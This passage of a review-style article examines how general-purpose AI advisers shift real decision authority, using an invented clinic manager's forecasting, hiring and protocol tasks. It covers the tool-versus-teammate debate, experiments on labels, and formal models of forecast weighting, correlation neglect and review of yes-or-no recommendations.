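# How AI advisers that work across many tasks change who decides

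## What an AI adviser does in a decision

An AI adviser is a machine learning system that gives a person predictions, insights or recommendations for a decision that the person formally makes. In credit scoring, for example, software estimates how likely an applicant is to default, and a loan officer approves or refuses the loan. Most AI advisers do a single job, but language model assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude produce text in response to almost any request, so one person can now take a medical question, a budget and a hiring problem to the same system. The person keeps the right to make each decision, but how much of the deciding they still do depends on at what stage they get the advice and how well they can check it.

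In an invented case, the manager of a small clinic gives her AI assistant three tasks and approves the result of each. On Monday she asks it to forecast how many patients will come in each week this winter. On Tuesday she gives it 140 applications for a nursing post and asks for a shortlist of six. On Wednesday she has it draft a treatment protocol for urinary infections, which the clinic's doctors will then follow.

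### Four places where advice can enter

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work a machine can take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an option and carrying it out. They wanted to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far, and they warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

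The assistant can perform all four functions in the winter forecast. It gathers past appointment records, and may leave out a year when an epidemic kept patients at home. It analyses the records and forecasts 410 visits a week. It then selects an option, proposing that the clinic hire two temporary nurses. If it has access to the staffing agency's website, it can also book them. A manager who examines only the proposal, however carefully, has checked one of the four functions, and the choice about whether to include the epidemic year may have affected the forecast more than any later step.

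Advice can also settle much of a decision without recommending anything, by limiting which options a person considers. The manager chooses freely among the six people on her shortlist, but the AI has already excluded 134 other applicants. If she would have liked one of them best, careful interviewing won't reveal that. Similarly, if the draft protocol compares two antibiotics fairly but never mentions waiting two days before prescribing, its reader can weigh the two drugs carefully and still overlook waiting, even if it is the better choice.

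An older scale, which goes back to the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, ranks the machine's share of the work in a single series of ten steps. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the design standard of the US aviation regulator, the FAA, gives a version that starts with no assistance. In later steps the machine offers every option, narrows them to a few, suggests one, acts if a person approves, and so on up to acting with no human involved. For tasks with much uncertainty and risk, the standard advises designers to let the machine do no more than suggest an option.

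That advice is sensible, but the scale ranks a shortlist below a single suggestion, and this order can be wrong when the question is who decides. If the assistant shows all 140 applicants and stars one, the manager can ignore the star. Showing her only six, with no star, counts as a lower level of automation but leaves her with less to choose from. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of work on human-AI collaboration, cites a second objection from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, which is that a single scale implies more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman puts automation and human control on separate axes, since a system can have a lot of both, as when a modern digital camera automates a great deal and the photographer still controls the picture.

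### Two early plans for the division of work

In the spring and summer of 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours, a sample of one, as he admitted. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, which meant looking for data, converting other people's measurements into comparable form and plotting graphs. Once he had the graphs, he saw the answers within seconds. He was also somewhat embarrassed to notice that he chose which problems to attempt largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

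*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria and judge the results, while computers would do the routine work that prepares a decision. Computers at the time could only solve problems that somebody had fully specified beforehand, but Licklider wanted them to help while the person was still working out what the problem was. He compared this to thinking with a colleague whose competence supplements one's own. The machine would gather information and do much of the analysis, and the person would select the course of action. Licklider also allowed the machine some elementary evaluation of courses of action and some diagnosis, though he expected its role in diagnosis to be secondary.

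Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed a programme he called augmentation. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defines this as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it, and covers the problems of diplomats, executives, lawyers and scientists. In his example, an architect works at a screen with a computer that Engelbart calls a "clerk". The clerk calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about the window. Engelbart thought a better machine alone would not be enough, and wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person together with tools, language and working methods.

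Tong traces the present dispute over "partner" and "tool" to Licklider's and Engelbart's texts. The two are closer than the dispute suggests, since both leave the goals and the final judgement with the person. Both also assume that the person understands the subject, as Licklider understood his graphs and Engelbart's architect understands buildings. The clinic manager understands staffing but knows much less about antibiotics, and her assistant will produce a protocol for them as readily as a staffing forecast.

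### One task or many

Suppose that the clinic also runs an older program whose only task is to flag test results that call for an urgent recall of the patient. This single-task adviser has one kind of output, and somebody can count how often it is wrong. If 20 patients in every 1,000 need recalling, the program catches 18 of them and also flags 98 of the 980 who are fine. That makes 116 flags, of which 18, or roughly one in six, are right. The rate looks poor, but knowing these figures lets the manager tell her staff that most flags will be false, that they must check every one, and that the program will miss about two patients in a thousand. The FAA asks for this kind of briefing because, when an event is rare, even a sensitive warning system produces mostly false alarms, and people who do not expect them stop paying attention.

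The assistant is a general-purpose adviser whose error rate differs from task to task, and nobody has measured it for most tasks. Developers publish test scores, but a score on medical examination questions is not an error rate for a particular clinic's protocols. Accurate forecasts over one winter are also little evidence that its advice on antibiotics is reliable. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that covering so many tasks can create an "illusion of universal competence", which hides how uneven the performance is. They add that language models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact, and that reliable estimates of uncertainty are harder to compute for them than for earlier predictive systems. A language model's output can also be partly right, which a simple count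 of errors does not capture.

The recall program only produces a flag, but the assistant also writes a paragraph explaining why applicant 37 belongs on the shortlist. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, an experimental study, points out that generative AI gives both a recommendation and an explanation, and that a fluent explanation may make the recommendation more credible even when the reasoning is weak. The explanation can help the manager find a mistake, such as reliance on a certificate the post does not require. But the assistant's explanations are as fluent for a bad shortlist as for a good one, so having an explanation is little evidence of whether the shortlist is good.

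The contrast is one of degree, because the recall program's error rate goes out of date when the clinic's patients change, and the manager could measure her assistant's accuracy on the forecasts by comparing them each week with the number of patients who came. She has no such check for the protocol.

### When the adviser also acts

So far, nothing happens until the manager acts. Now suppose she connects the assistant to the clinic's email and calendar and tells it to fill the post. It reads the applications, ranks them, invites six people, rejects 134 and books the interviews. It is now an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions itself, so it both advises and acts. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of the term. OpenAI, for example, describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic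 stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use.

The change from adviser to agent is gradual. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a chemistry review, ranks laboratory systems by autonomy. At the lowest level, the system only proposes actions, and a human selects and executes each one. At the next level, the system can call software and databases but does not control any equipment. At a higher level, machine-generated procedures run the equipment, and a human authorises the key steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) also starts with the user in charge, as the operator of an agent that acts only when the user invokes it. The paper recommends this level for high-stakes work that needs expertise.

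The agent still has to detect when a choice depends on the user's preferences, and pause. The same paper raises this as an open question for developers. For example, the choice of whether to consider a strong application that arrived a day late may depend on the manager's preferences, but it comes up in the middle of a chain of errands, where she would not think to look for it. She may also misunderstand when she needs to take over, as some participants did in a study of agent users that Lassiter and Bent cite.

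### Words for what people do with advice

*Trust* is an attitude, the expectation that the adviser will serve a person well where they cannot check its advice. *Reliance* is behaviour, and is measured by how far the person's decision follows the advice. The manager trusts the assistant on antibiotics if she expects its draft to be sound, and she relies on it if she signs the draft. In *Trust in automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for people to understand completely. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also rely on a system to save time or effort, so the manager may distrust the forecast but still staff to it because the rota is due at five. Lee and See note that reliance is often a matter of degree. The manager might hire one temporary nurse when the assistant proposed two.

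*Overreliance* means following advice that is wrong, as when she signs a protocol with a mistaken dose. Some researchers, including Ibrahim and colleagues, also use the term for handing the system a task that one should have kept. *Underreliance* means rejecting advice that is right, as when she dismisses an accurate forecast and runs short of nurses in January. One cause is *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is accurate. For example, she might refuse to open any more forecasts after last winter's failed badly, however good the new ones are.

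*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, uses a definition from earlier work on automation that covers two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong suggestion, as when the manager staffs to the forecast even though the receptionist reports that bookings already exceed it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine failed to detect it, as when the manager doesn't check an applicant's lapsed nursing licence because the assistant raised no concern about it. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a real example from medicine. Clinicians in one study accepted wrong automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases, which led to unnecessary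 drugs in 10 per cent.

Researchers now measure *augmentation* as a human and an AI together doing better than the human alone. *Complementarity* means that they do better together than the better of the two would alone. Imagine 100 staffing decisions, of which a manager would get 70 right by herself and an AI assistant would get 85 right. If she cannot tell its good advice from its bad, she does best to follow it every time. She will then overrely on it by following wrong advice 15 times, but she will still get 85 decisions right, so a count of overreliance does not by itself show that she chose badly. Her 85 is augmentation, but complementarity requires at least 86. To reach that, she must correct more of the assistant's mistakes than she adds by overruling it when it was right, which is hard to do. According to Tong, human-AI teams tend to do worse than the AI alone in tasks of judgement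 and decision, and do better when the task is to create content.

*Human oversight* is a person's ability to understand, question, correct or stop what the system does. The manager has some oversight of the shortlist if she can open the 134 rejected applications and put one back into consideration, but she has almost none once the rejection letters have gone out.

The last pair of terms comes from an economic model of organisations. *Formal authority* is the recognised right to make a decision, and *real authority* is actual control over it. The manager has formal authority over all three of her tasks. She probably also has real authority over staffing, since she knows her clinic and can see when a forecast looks odd. But if she cannot judge the protocol's choice of drugs and signs the draft unchanged, the assistant has real authority over what the doctors prescribe.

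## Arguments over whether such a system is a tool or a partner

A manager who signs a protocol she cannot judge uses her AI assistant differently from how she uses a calculator, so some researchers would call the assistant a teammate or partner. Others insist that it is a tool, however capable it becomes, because a person has to stay in charge of it and answer for what it does. Much of the disagreement comes from treating several questions about the system as one.

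### What the two words imply

According to Times Higher Education's *Generative AI is not just a tool for learning*, calling AI a tool suggests that it is morally neutral and that the user has a high degree of control and is responsible when something goes wrong. People may not notice the word's effect on them. In an experiment the article cites, metaphors for crime influenced how participants thought about crime, but only 2 per cent of them mentioned the metaphor when explaining their answers.

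Calling an AI system a "teammate" implies more than that it is useful. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written mainly with military work in mind, takes its definition of a team from research on human teams: the members have common goals and assigned roles, and they depend on one another. By this definition, a soldier's gun, helmet and map are not teammates, however much the soldier relies on them. Neither are people who report to the same officer but receive separate orders.

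Whether an AI system counts as a partner depends on at least four things: whether it takes initiative, shares the goal, adapts to the person it works with, and can answer for the result. It can have some of these traits without the others. A search dog takes initiative and adapts to its handler, but nobody holds it accountable for missing a victim. A doctor filling in at a clinic answers for her prescriptions even if she has never met the clinic's manager.

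Initiative is a matter of degree, and the National Academies committee considers whom an autonomous system is independent from and what it is independent to do. By that test, a person who acts only on orders has little autonomy, while a spacecraft component that puts itself into safe mode has a lot. *What's in a Name?* (Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson, 2026) cites a definition under which an AI counts as a teammate only from the fifth step of the ten-step automation scale, where the machine acts if a person approves. The clinic's assistant would not meet this definition while it only drafts interview invitations, but it would if the manager changed its settings to let it send the ones she approves.

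Shared goals are harder to define. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, ask what it means to share a goal with an AI, and at what level. The manager and the assistant both work towards a shortlist of six, but she wants the list so that she can hire a nurse who will stay, and her request may not have mentioned staying.

A manager and an AI assistant can adapt to each other. The manager may learn that the assistant's forecasts are too high after a public holiday, and the assistant may record that she prefers permanent staff to temporary ones. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on decision support, concludes that static interfaces limit how effective AI can be. But adapting to a user does not by itself make a system a partner, since a spelling checker that learns its user's surname also adapts, and people still regard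 it as a tool.

Whoever is accountable for a result must be able to explain the decision, accept blame and put things right. The National Academies committee and the critics of the word "teammate" both assign this responsibility to humans, but they disagree over whether a system that cannot take it on may still be called a teammate.

### The case for "teammate"

The committee accepted that current AI systems fall well short of being good teammates. It still wanted designers to use the team as their model, because doing so would make them ask what each member has to do, know and contribute. It argued that a person and an AI system can meet the definition of a team if they depend on each other in a complex task that neither could manage alone. Members of good teams also back one another up and adapt when conditions change. The committee expected more capable machines to need more of this coordination.

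The committee disagreed that a teammate has to be human, pointing out that armed forces have long worked with birds and other animals. After an apartment block collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, search dogs and drones worked with military and police personnel. A dog can be an important part of such a team without searching the way a person would. The committee also rejected the idea that teammates need equal abilities, responsibilities or authority. It reported that researchers generally agree a human should be in charge, partly because people are legally and morally responsible for their actions and partly because they work better when they are more engaged.

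The committee judges that human-AI teams will do better than people or machines alone only if the people can understand and predict the system, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time. Engineers often group such requirements into observability (a person can see what the system is doing and why), predictability (she can anticipate what it will do next), and directability (she can change its course). The clinic's assistant is fairly directable, since the manager can tell it to redo a shortlist. Predictability is more of a problem for a general-purpose adviser because its reliability varies from task to task.

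Much of the committee's evidence comes from human teams. In studies of military teams in training, for example, the most successful teams communicated clearly and took on extra tasks when needed. These findings are a good reason to want AI systems that do the same, but they don't show that people who work with an AI will get the benefits of teamwork. Harris-Watson and colleagues warn that renaming the system does not guarantee those benefits.

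### The case for "tool"

Ben Shneiderman, the computer scientist who put automation and human control on separate axes, argues against describing AI as a teammate. According to the National Academies committee, he doubts that designers can deliver a perfect teammate and fears that users will be misled and disappointed. He prefers names such as "supertools", "tele-bots" and "active appliances", which make it clearer that the machine serves a person's goals and the person remains in control.

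Oren Etzioni, another computer scientist, argues in *Can AI Make the Team*, an article in Communications of the ACM, that the word "partner" anthropomorphises AI. He says people have to consider a human partner's feelings but need only care about a machine's answers. In the same article, Karen Panetta, a dean at Tufts University, disagrees and calls it "essential" for people to partner with AI. But she would not let it make decisions without humans taking part, so she and Etzioni hardly disagree about who should decide.

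Responsibility is probably the best reason to avoid the word "partner". A partner in a medical practice can share the liability for its mistakes, and a colleague can lose her job over one. If the manager thinks of the assistant as a partner, she may feel only half responsible for the protocol, even though the assistant cannot take on any of the responsibility. Tong lists accountability as an unresolved problem of the teammate approach. The National Academies committee can reply that a search dog carries no responsibility either and is still part of the team. That reply works for dogs because nobody is tempted to blame them, but people may not be as clear-headed about a system that writes fluent explanations of its choices.

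The critics also worry about misplaced trust. Samu and colleagues describe a "fluency trap", in which fluent AI often increases trust without improving decisions. This supports the worry, but the cause is the fluent output, and calling the system a tool would not change that.

The word "tool" can mislead too, by overstating the user's control. The manager chooses freely from her shortlist, but only after the assistant has excluded 134 people. A hammer doesn't narrow its user's options in this way. The word also draws attention to the user's mistakes and away from the developer's, which matters when courts and colleagues decide who is to blame.

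Some researchers base their answer on the system's mental abilities. The opening post of *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a discussion on a forum for human factors specialists, reports that some do not consider AI a teammate because it lacks robust mental models (internal representations of the task and of the other members) and has limited self-awareness. According to the post, others think a teammate doesn't need human cognition, and they too point to search dogs. The dispute is also about how to build the system, as in the title of *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of essays in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. The answer to that question can be a matter of degree.

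### Handlers and sidekicks

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, takes the comparison with dogs much further. He writes mainly about military AI whose users cannot see how it reaches a result, and proposes that they think of themselves as its handlers. The handler of a combat dog cannot see into the dog's mind either, but she knows the dog, can sense when it is likely to misbehave, and decides when to take off the leash. If it makes a mistake, she is responsible, because judging that risk was her job.

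Wood wants the handlers of AI systems to be present from the training phase. They should know what data the system learns from and what mistakes it makes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether using it is lawful and safe, and stop a strike that would put too many civilians at risk. Afterwards, they would help technicians find out what went wrong. He thinks this familiarity matters more than a technical explanation of each output, though he grants that explanations can help a handler who already knows the system.

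Wood also lists ways AI differs from a dog. A fault in a networked AI can spread to many machines at once, whereas a dog's mistake affects only that dog. Dogs fail out of fear or frenzy, while AI systems fail because of programming errors, bad data or enemy interference, so handlers have to look for different signs. He also worries that handlers will become too attached. He cites a report of a bomb disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot, even though one reason for using robots is to spare soldiers such risks.

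The handler model has an advantage over "teammate" because it makes clear who is responsible before anything goes wrong. But it fits the clinic less well than the battlefield. The manager took no part in training her assistant, and its developer may replace the underlying model without consulting her. She also knows the assistant only from the tasks she has tried. A search dog does one kind of work, while someone with a general-purpose adviser can bring it a new kind of problem every week, and Wood himself expects new environments to be difficult for AI systems.

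Wood favors the word "teammate". He thinks handlers should view AI systems as collaborators whether or not the systems really are agents, because treating an unpredictable system like a hammer is risky or even negligent. Shneiderman expects the word to mislead people. Both are predicting how the wording will affect people, and Wood's conceptual argument cannot show which prediction is right.

*Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate*, by Bruni and colleagues, proposes the sidekick, a figure from popular and literary culture who does work and also helps someone else do it. The clinic's assistant does work when it books the interviews, and helps with the manager's work when it suggests questions for her to ask. Bruni and colleagues applied the idea to intelligence analysis, aircraft maintenance and missile defence. By their own assessment, it led them to design considerations that previous approaches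 would have missed. Shneiderman's objection applies to the sidekick too, since he names it, along with the teammate and the buddy, as something that designers may be unable to deliver.

### Experiments on the label

Companies including Google and Asana already offer "AI teammates". Harris-Watson and colleagues ran three studies to test whether the name matters. They measured how far people attributed a mind to the AI, in terms of both agency (such as planning and setting goals) and conscious experience (such as having feelings). They also measured acceptance, which covered how useful and easy to work with people found the AI and how much they trusted it.

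The first study was a survey of 751 US employees who used AI at least once a week. Those who saw their AI as a teammate tended to attribute more of a mind to it than those who saw it as a tool. Employees who attributed more agency to their AI also found it more useful and easier to use. A survey like this cannot show whether people value a system because they regard it as a teammate or start to regard it as one after it has served them well.

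In the second study, 485 students read about a human or an AI joining their team, described as either a "teammate" or a "support". Students rated the AI's agency at 4.68 out of 7 when it was called a teammate and 4.35 when it was called a support, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The label had no clear effect on how much conscious experience they attributed to the AI, and it made no difference to how they saw the human.

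The third study compared the labels "teammate" and "tool" among 505 students, and the newcomer was always an AI. This time, "teammate" led students to see more agency and more conscious experience in the AI. Students who saw more agency in it also rated it as more useful and easier to work with, and were more willing to work with it. Through perceived agency, the label raised these three ratings slightly, by 0.10, 0.09 and 0.13 respectively. With perceived mind held constant, however, "teammate" lowered them by 0.27, 0.42 and 0.35. The opposing effects partly offset each other, and two of the three ratings showed no significant simple correlation with the label.

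Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest that "teammate" may make people feel that their jobs are under threat. In Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?*, Harris-Watson adds that employees might resist the term or feel that their organisation is devaluing them. The paper recommends words in between, such as "support" or "assistant". The advice is reasonable but tentative, because the negative effect did not appear consistently across the studies. The students in both experiments also judged an AI from a short description, without ever working with one. The researchers excluded nearly half of the participants, largely for failing checks on attention and comprehension. Greater acceptance could also do harm, for example if a friendlier label made the manager readier to accept a protocol with a mistaken dose.

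A smaller experiment introduced an AI to participants as either a tool or a teammate, then asked them about team cohesion and trust. Participants did not necessarily see the AI in the role the researchers gave it, which agrees with Harris-Watson and colleagues' distinction between giving a system a role and getting people to see it in that role. Participants who saw the AI as a teammate reported more team cohesion, especially if they also trusted it.

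The word "tool" may also have a drawback. Guillory, Nastasi and colleagues (2026), in a conference poster from a US naval laboratory, found that people whose technology had the role of "tool" thought they were more accurate than did people whose technology had the role of "teammate". One possible explanation is that people take credit for what a tool does but share credit with a teammate. If so, a manager who calls her AI assistant a tool might trust it less but trust her own judgement of its output too much. People can feel more accurate without being more accurate, so the result does not show which word is better.

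### Several roles in one day

Hughes and Habli examined 53 papers that reported experiments on "human-AI teams" and sorted the teams by how their members depended on one another, whether their roles were interchangeable, who led, and how they communicated. Most of the studies used one of five types of team.

| Type | How the work goes | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | The AI recommends, then one person decides | 18 |
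| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more members with different roles work as a unit and share the lead | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person leads and one AI responds, back and forth, typically because neither can do the whole task | 6 |
| Paired equanimity | One person and one AI do the same job and share the lead | 4 |
| Group equanimity | Three or more members do the same job and share the lead | 3 |

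The most common type is the AI assistant, and Hughes and Habli find it hard to say how this AI is more than a tool, because the person could do the whole task alone and is the only one who makes a final decision. If a team had to include an AI that has unique abilities and that people perceive as a teammate, 25 of the 54 studies in the papers they reviewed would no longer count as research on teams. These proportions are rough because Hughes and Habli included only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, and one of them did the sorting alone.

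The typology sorts experiments, but its categories also fit different parts of the clinic manager's day. In the morning the assistant ranks applicants and she picks six, so it is an AI assistant in the table's narrow sense. After lunch she and the assistant build a rota. She knows which nurses cannot work together, the assistant has the booking data, and they go back and forth until the rota works, as in a forced dependency. At a later staff meeting, three people and the assistant each propose a way to shorten waiting times, and the group settles on one. This resembles group equanimity. Hughes and Habli's example is a quiz team in which several people and an AI each offer an answer before they agree on one.

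The same software can be a tool in one task and a partner in another, depending on how people have arranged the work, so a single label for the product will be wrong for some of its uses. Research findings from one arrangement are also hard to apply to another. Hughes and Habli doubt that lessons about shared leadership, drawn from a video game in which a person and an AI both try to score goals, apply when one person has the final say. A manager also has to adjust between arrangements. If she gets used to treating the assistant as an equal in a meeting, she may be slower to overrule it the next morning on a shortlist that she alone has to defend.

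### What evidence can settle

Initiative is the easiest of the four questions to study. An observer can record how often the assistant acts without a request and what it does when nobody replies. How much initiative it should take is a design choice for its developer and the clinic. Researchers can also measure adaptation by changing what a user knows or prefers and checking whether the advice changes to match, and by testing whether users learn to predict the system's mistakes.

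Experiments can answer part of the question about shared goals. Suppose the manager asks for six applicants and only four are qualified. An assistant that returns four names and explains why serves her purpose better than one that adds two weak candidates to reach six. Repeated tests of this kind would show how reliably an assistant serves her purpose, but not whether it wants the clinic to have a good nurse. Some researchers cited by Harris-Watson and colleagues think that a teammate must have needs or feelings of its own, so for them helpful behaviour alone could never make the assistant a teammate. Its behaviour is still what matters for deciding when to rely on it.

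Laws, employers and professional bodies assign responsibility for the protocol, so no experiment can determine who should have it. But evidence can show whether the person they choose can fulfil it. A NATO working group cited by the National Academies committee concluded that meaningful control requires freedom of choice, the ability to change what the system does, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour. The manager is free to reject the draft protocol and has time to do so, but she doesn't know enough about antibiotics to tell whether she should. Calling the assistant a tool would leave her responsible for the protocol without making her any better able to judge it. The clinic could instead ask one of its doctors to check and sign the protocol.

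## Formal models of advice and authority

A doctor who checks the clinic's protocol may correct a wrong dose or change a right one, so whether her check improves on the protocol depends on how often she does each. Researchers can use mathematical models to calculate when such checks help, and to identify when an adviser settles most decisions even though a person signs every one. But to give exact answers, the models must leave out most of what happens in a clinic, including some things that matter.

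### Averaging two forecasts

Suppose the clinic manager expects 430 visits a week this winter and her AI assistant forecasts 410. If neither tends to guess too high or too low, how far she should move towards the AI's figure depends on three quantities. The standard deviations of her errors, h, and of the AI's errors, a, measure the typical size of their misses. The covariance of their errors, c, measures how far the two miss in the same direction, and equals the correlation between their errors multiplied by h and a.

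If she puts a weight w on the AI's forecast and 1 − w on her own, the variance of the combined error (the square of its standard deviation) is

w²a² + (1 − w)²h² + 2w(1 − w)c

and the weight that makes this as small as possible is

w = (h² − c) / (h² + a² − 2c).

Bates and Granger proposed weights of this kind in 1969, and *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, gives versions for any number of forecasts.

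Suppose h is 10 visits, a is 6, and the errors are independent, so c is zero. The best weight on the AI is then 100/136, or 0.74, which gives a forecast of about 415. The combined error has a standard deviation of 5.1, lower than the AI's 6. The manager is a much worse forecaster than the AI, but her estimate still helps because her errors are independent of the AI's.

Now suppose the manager and the AI worked from the same appointment records, so that an odd year in the records misleads both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, c is 30. If she keeps the weight of 0.74 on the AI's forecast, the combined error is 6.2, and she would have done better to copy the forecast. The best weight is now 0.92, which lowers the error only to 5.96. At a correlation of 0.6, the best weight on the AI's forecast reaches 1, and her own estimate adds nothing.

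Researchers call her mistake *correlation neglect*, which means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. In this example it leads her to give the AI too little weight, because she overrates what her own estimate adds.

Ignoring correlations is sometimes reasonable. *Forecast combinations* describes studies in which methods that ignored them did better than methods that tried to account for them, because people often estimate correlations badly from past data. The manager couldn't calculate c from a single winter either, but she can ask what the forecast is based on. If the assistant used only the records she had already studied, she has less reason to average its forecast with her own.

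### When the person and the AI share evidence

Agreement can mislead people more than disagreement can. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and raise a false alarm for 1 per cent of healthy patients. If one flags a patient and the other's verdict is not yet known, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5 per cent. If both flag the patient, and they used independent evidence, the chance is 83.1 per cent.

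Suppose instead that the AI reads the same X-ray as the doctor and flags exactly the patients she does. Its flag then adds no information, and the chance is still 6.5 per cent. A doctor who ignores the overlap will believe the chance is 83 per cent and may start treatment.

Amin and colleagues describe the evidence about a question as a pool of cues, such as test results or the patient's appearance. The person and the AI each have some of these cues, and the *overlap* is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Amin and colleagues show that the benefit of advice equals the value of the AI's new information minus a penalty for how badly the person uses it. For a person who combined the evidence perfectly, the penalty would be zero, so advice could never make her decisions worse on average. For a person who ignores the overlap, the penalty can exceed the value of the new information,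 in which case advice makes her decisions worse on average.

The same MIT-led team applied this idea to yes-or-no questions in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which MIT announced in late November 2026. The paper describes a worker by two numbers. The first is how well she allows for the overlap. The second is how much weight she gives the AI's evidence compared with what she should give it. The paper calls this trust, but in the terms defined earlier it measures reliance.

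They then compare the accuracy of the person alone, the AI alone and the person with the AI's advice. Any of the three can be the most accurate, depending on the AI's ability and the overlap. They call the result "complementarity" when the person with advice is the most accurate, "impairment" when the person would do better without the advice, and "automation" when the AI would do better without the person.

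If a worker ignores the overlap completely and gives the AI's evidence full weight, the AI can make her less accurate. With an overlap of 0.9, this happens when the AI's capability (the paper's measure of how informative someone's evidence is) is less than 80 per cent of hers. Above about 107 per cent, the AI does better alone than the two do together, so her work with it is worth having only between those levels. With an overlap of 0.5, any AI makes her more accurate, but the AI does better alone once its capability exceeds about 162 per cent of hers.

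The harm in the impairment region is small, however. If a worker answers 76 per cent of questions correctly alone and the AI answers 67 per cent correctly, with an overlap of 0.9, the paper's formula predicts that she will get 75.2 per cent right with its advice. Under the formula, the loss never exceeds about one and a half percentage points as long as she gives the AI no more than full weight, but overtrust can make it larger.

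Trusting the AI less would protect this worker, because she would double-count less. But it would also make her underuse the advice of a strong AI that has information she lacks. Kong and colleagues conclude that the best level of trust depends on the AI and the task. This is a problem for someone who uses one assistant for everything. A manager who has learned to discount its staffing forecasts may also discount its advice on antibiotics, even though that advice adds far more to what she knows.

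Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, an existing experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered alone, said how confident they were, saw a response from one of two language models, and answered again. In the 2,199 usable pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 61.2 to 82.4 per cent. But the workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. With GPT-4o, the stronger language model, they got 85.1 per cent right, compared with 88.4 for GPT-4o alone. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, they did about as well as the AI alone.

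These data do not show much harm from correlation neglect. The researchers rejected the hypothesis that workers ignored the overlap completely, and the overlap was small, at about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. At the low weight these workers gave the AI, impairment would require an overlap above 0.86. So the study found that people underused good advice, but it could hardly test the model's warning about redundant advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence for that warning. It found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own information.

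Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI's using only her stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92 per cent of disagreements, while real workers did so in 70 per cent. It raised accuracy from 85.1 to 87.7 per cent. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. The researchers' explanation is that workers, unlike the rule, could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning. The model does not capture this, because the AI's message in it is a single measure of how strongly its evidence favours yes or no. Real assistants write explanations, which can help a reader find a weak argument or persuade her to accept one. Amin and colleagues cite work showing that a persuader can exploit correlation neglect to manipulate what people believe.

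To reduce double-counting, both MIT papers recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss, so that more of the advice is new to them. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), the university's announcement of the study, suggests changing the interface. When a radiologist is likely to take the AI's agreement as proof that a wrong diagnosis is right, the interface could show her how uncertain the AI is and prompt her to look at other sources. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) favours collecting the human's and the AI's judgements independently and then aggregating them. This stops the AI's answer from influencing the person's, but it doesn't remove the overlap if both studied the same records.

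Amin and colleagues also conclude that automation is "ultimately unavoidable" if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. The condition matters because, in their model, a person who understood the overlap would always do at least as well as the AI alone. The model does not include learning, and they leave for future work how people might discover, over repeated use, when the AI's advice contains new information.

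### Reviewing yes-or-no recommendations

Often a person cannot average her view with the AI's. The assistant recommends inviting an applicant or not, and the manager accepts the recommendation or overturns it. Call the share of its recommendations that are right p. Suppose that she catches a share k of its errors and wrongly overturns a share f of its correct answers. Her review increases the number of right decisions only if

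(1 − p)k > pf, which is the same as k/f > p/(1 − p).

If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, a person who can overrule it improves accuracy only if the share of its errors she catches is more than nine times the share of its correct answers she overturns. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, the first share must be more than 99 times the second.

The next table shows a hypothetical reviewer making 1,000 decisions with three AI advisers. With each adviser, she catches 60 per cent of the errors and overturns 5 per cent of the correct answers.

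| AI right before review | k/f must exceed | Right decisions after review | Share of her objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 2.3 | 845 | 84% |
| 900 | 9 | 915 | 57% |
| 990 | 99 | about 946 | 11% |

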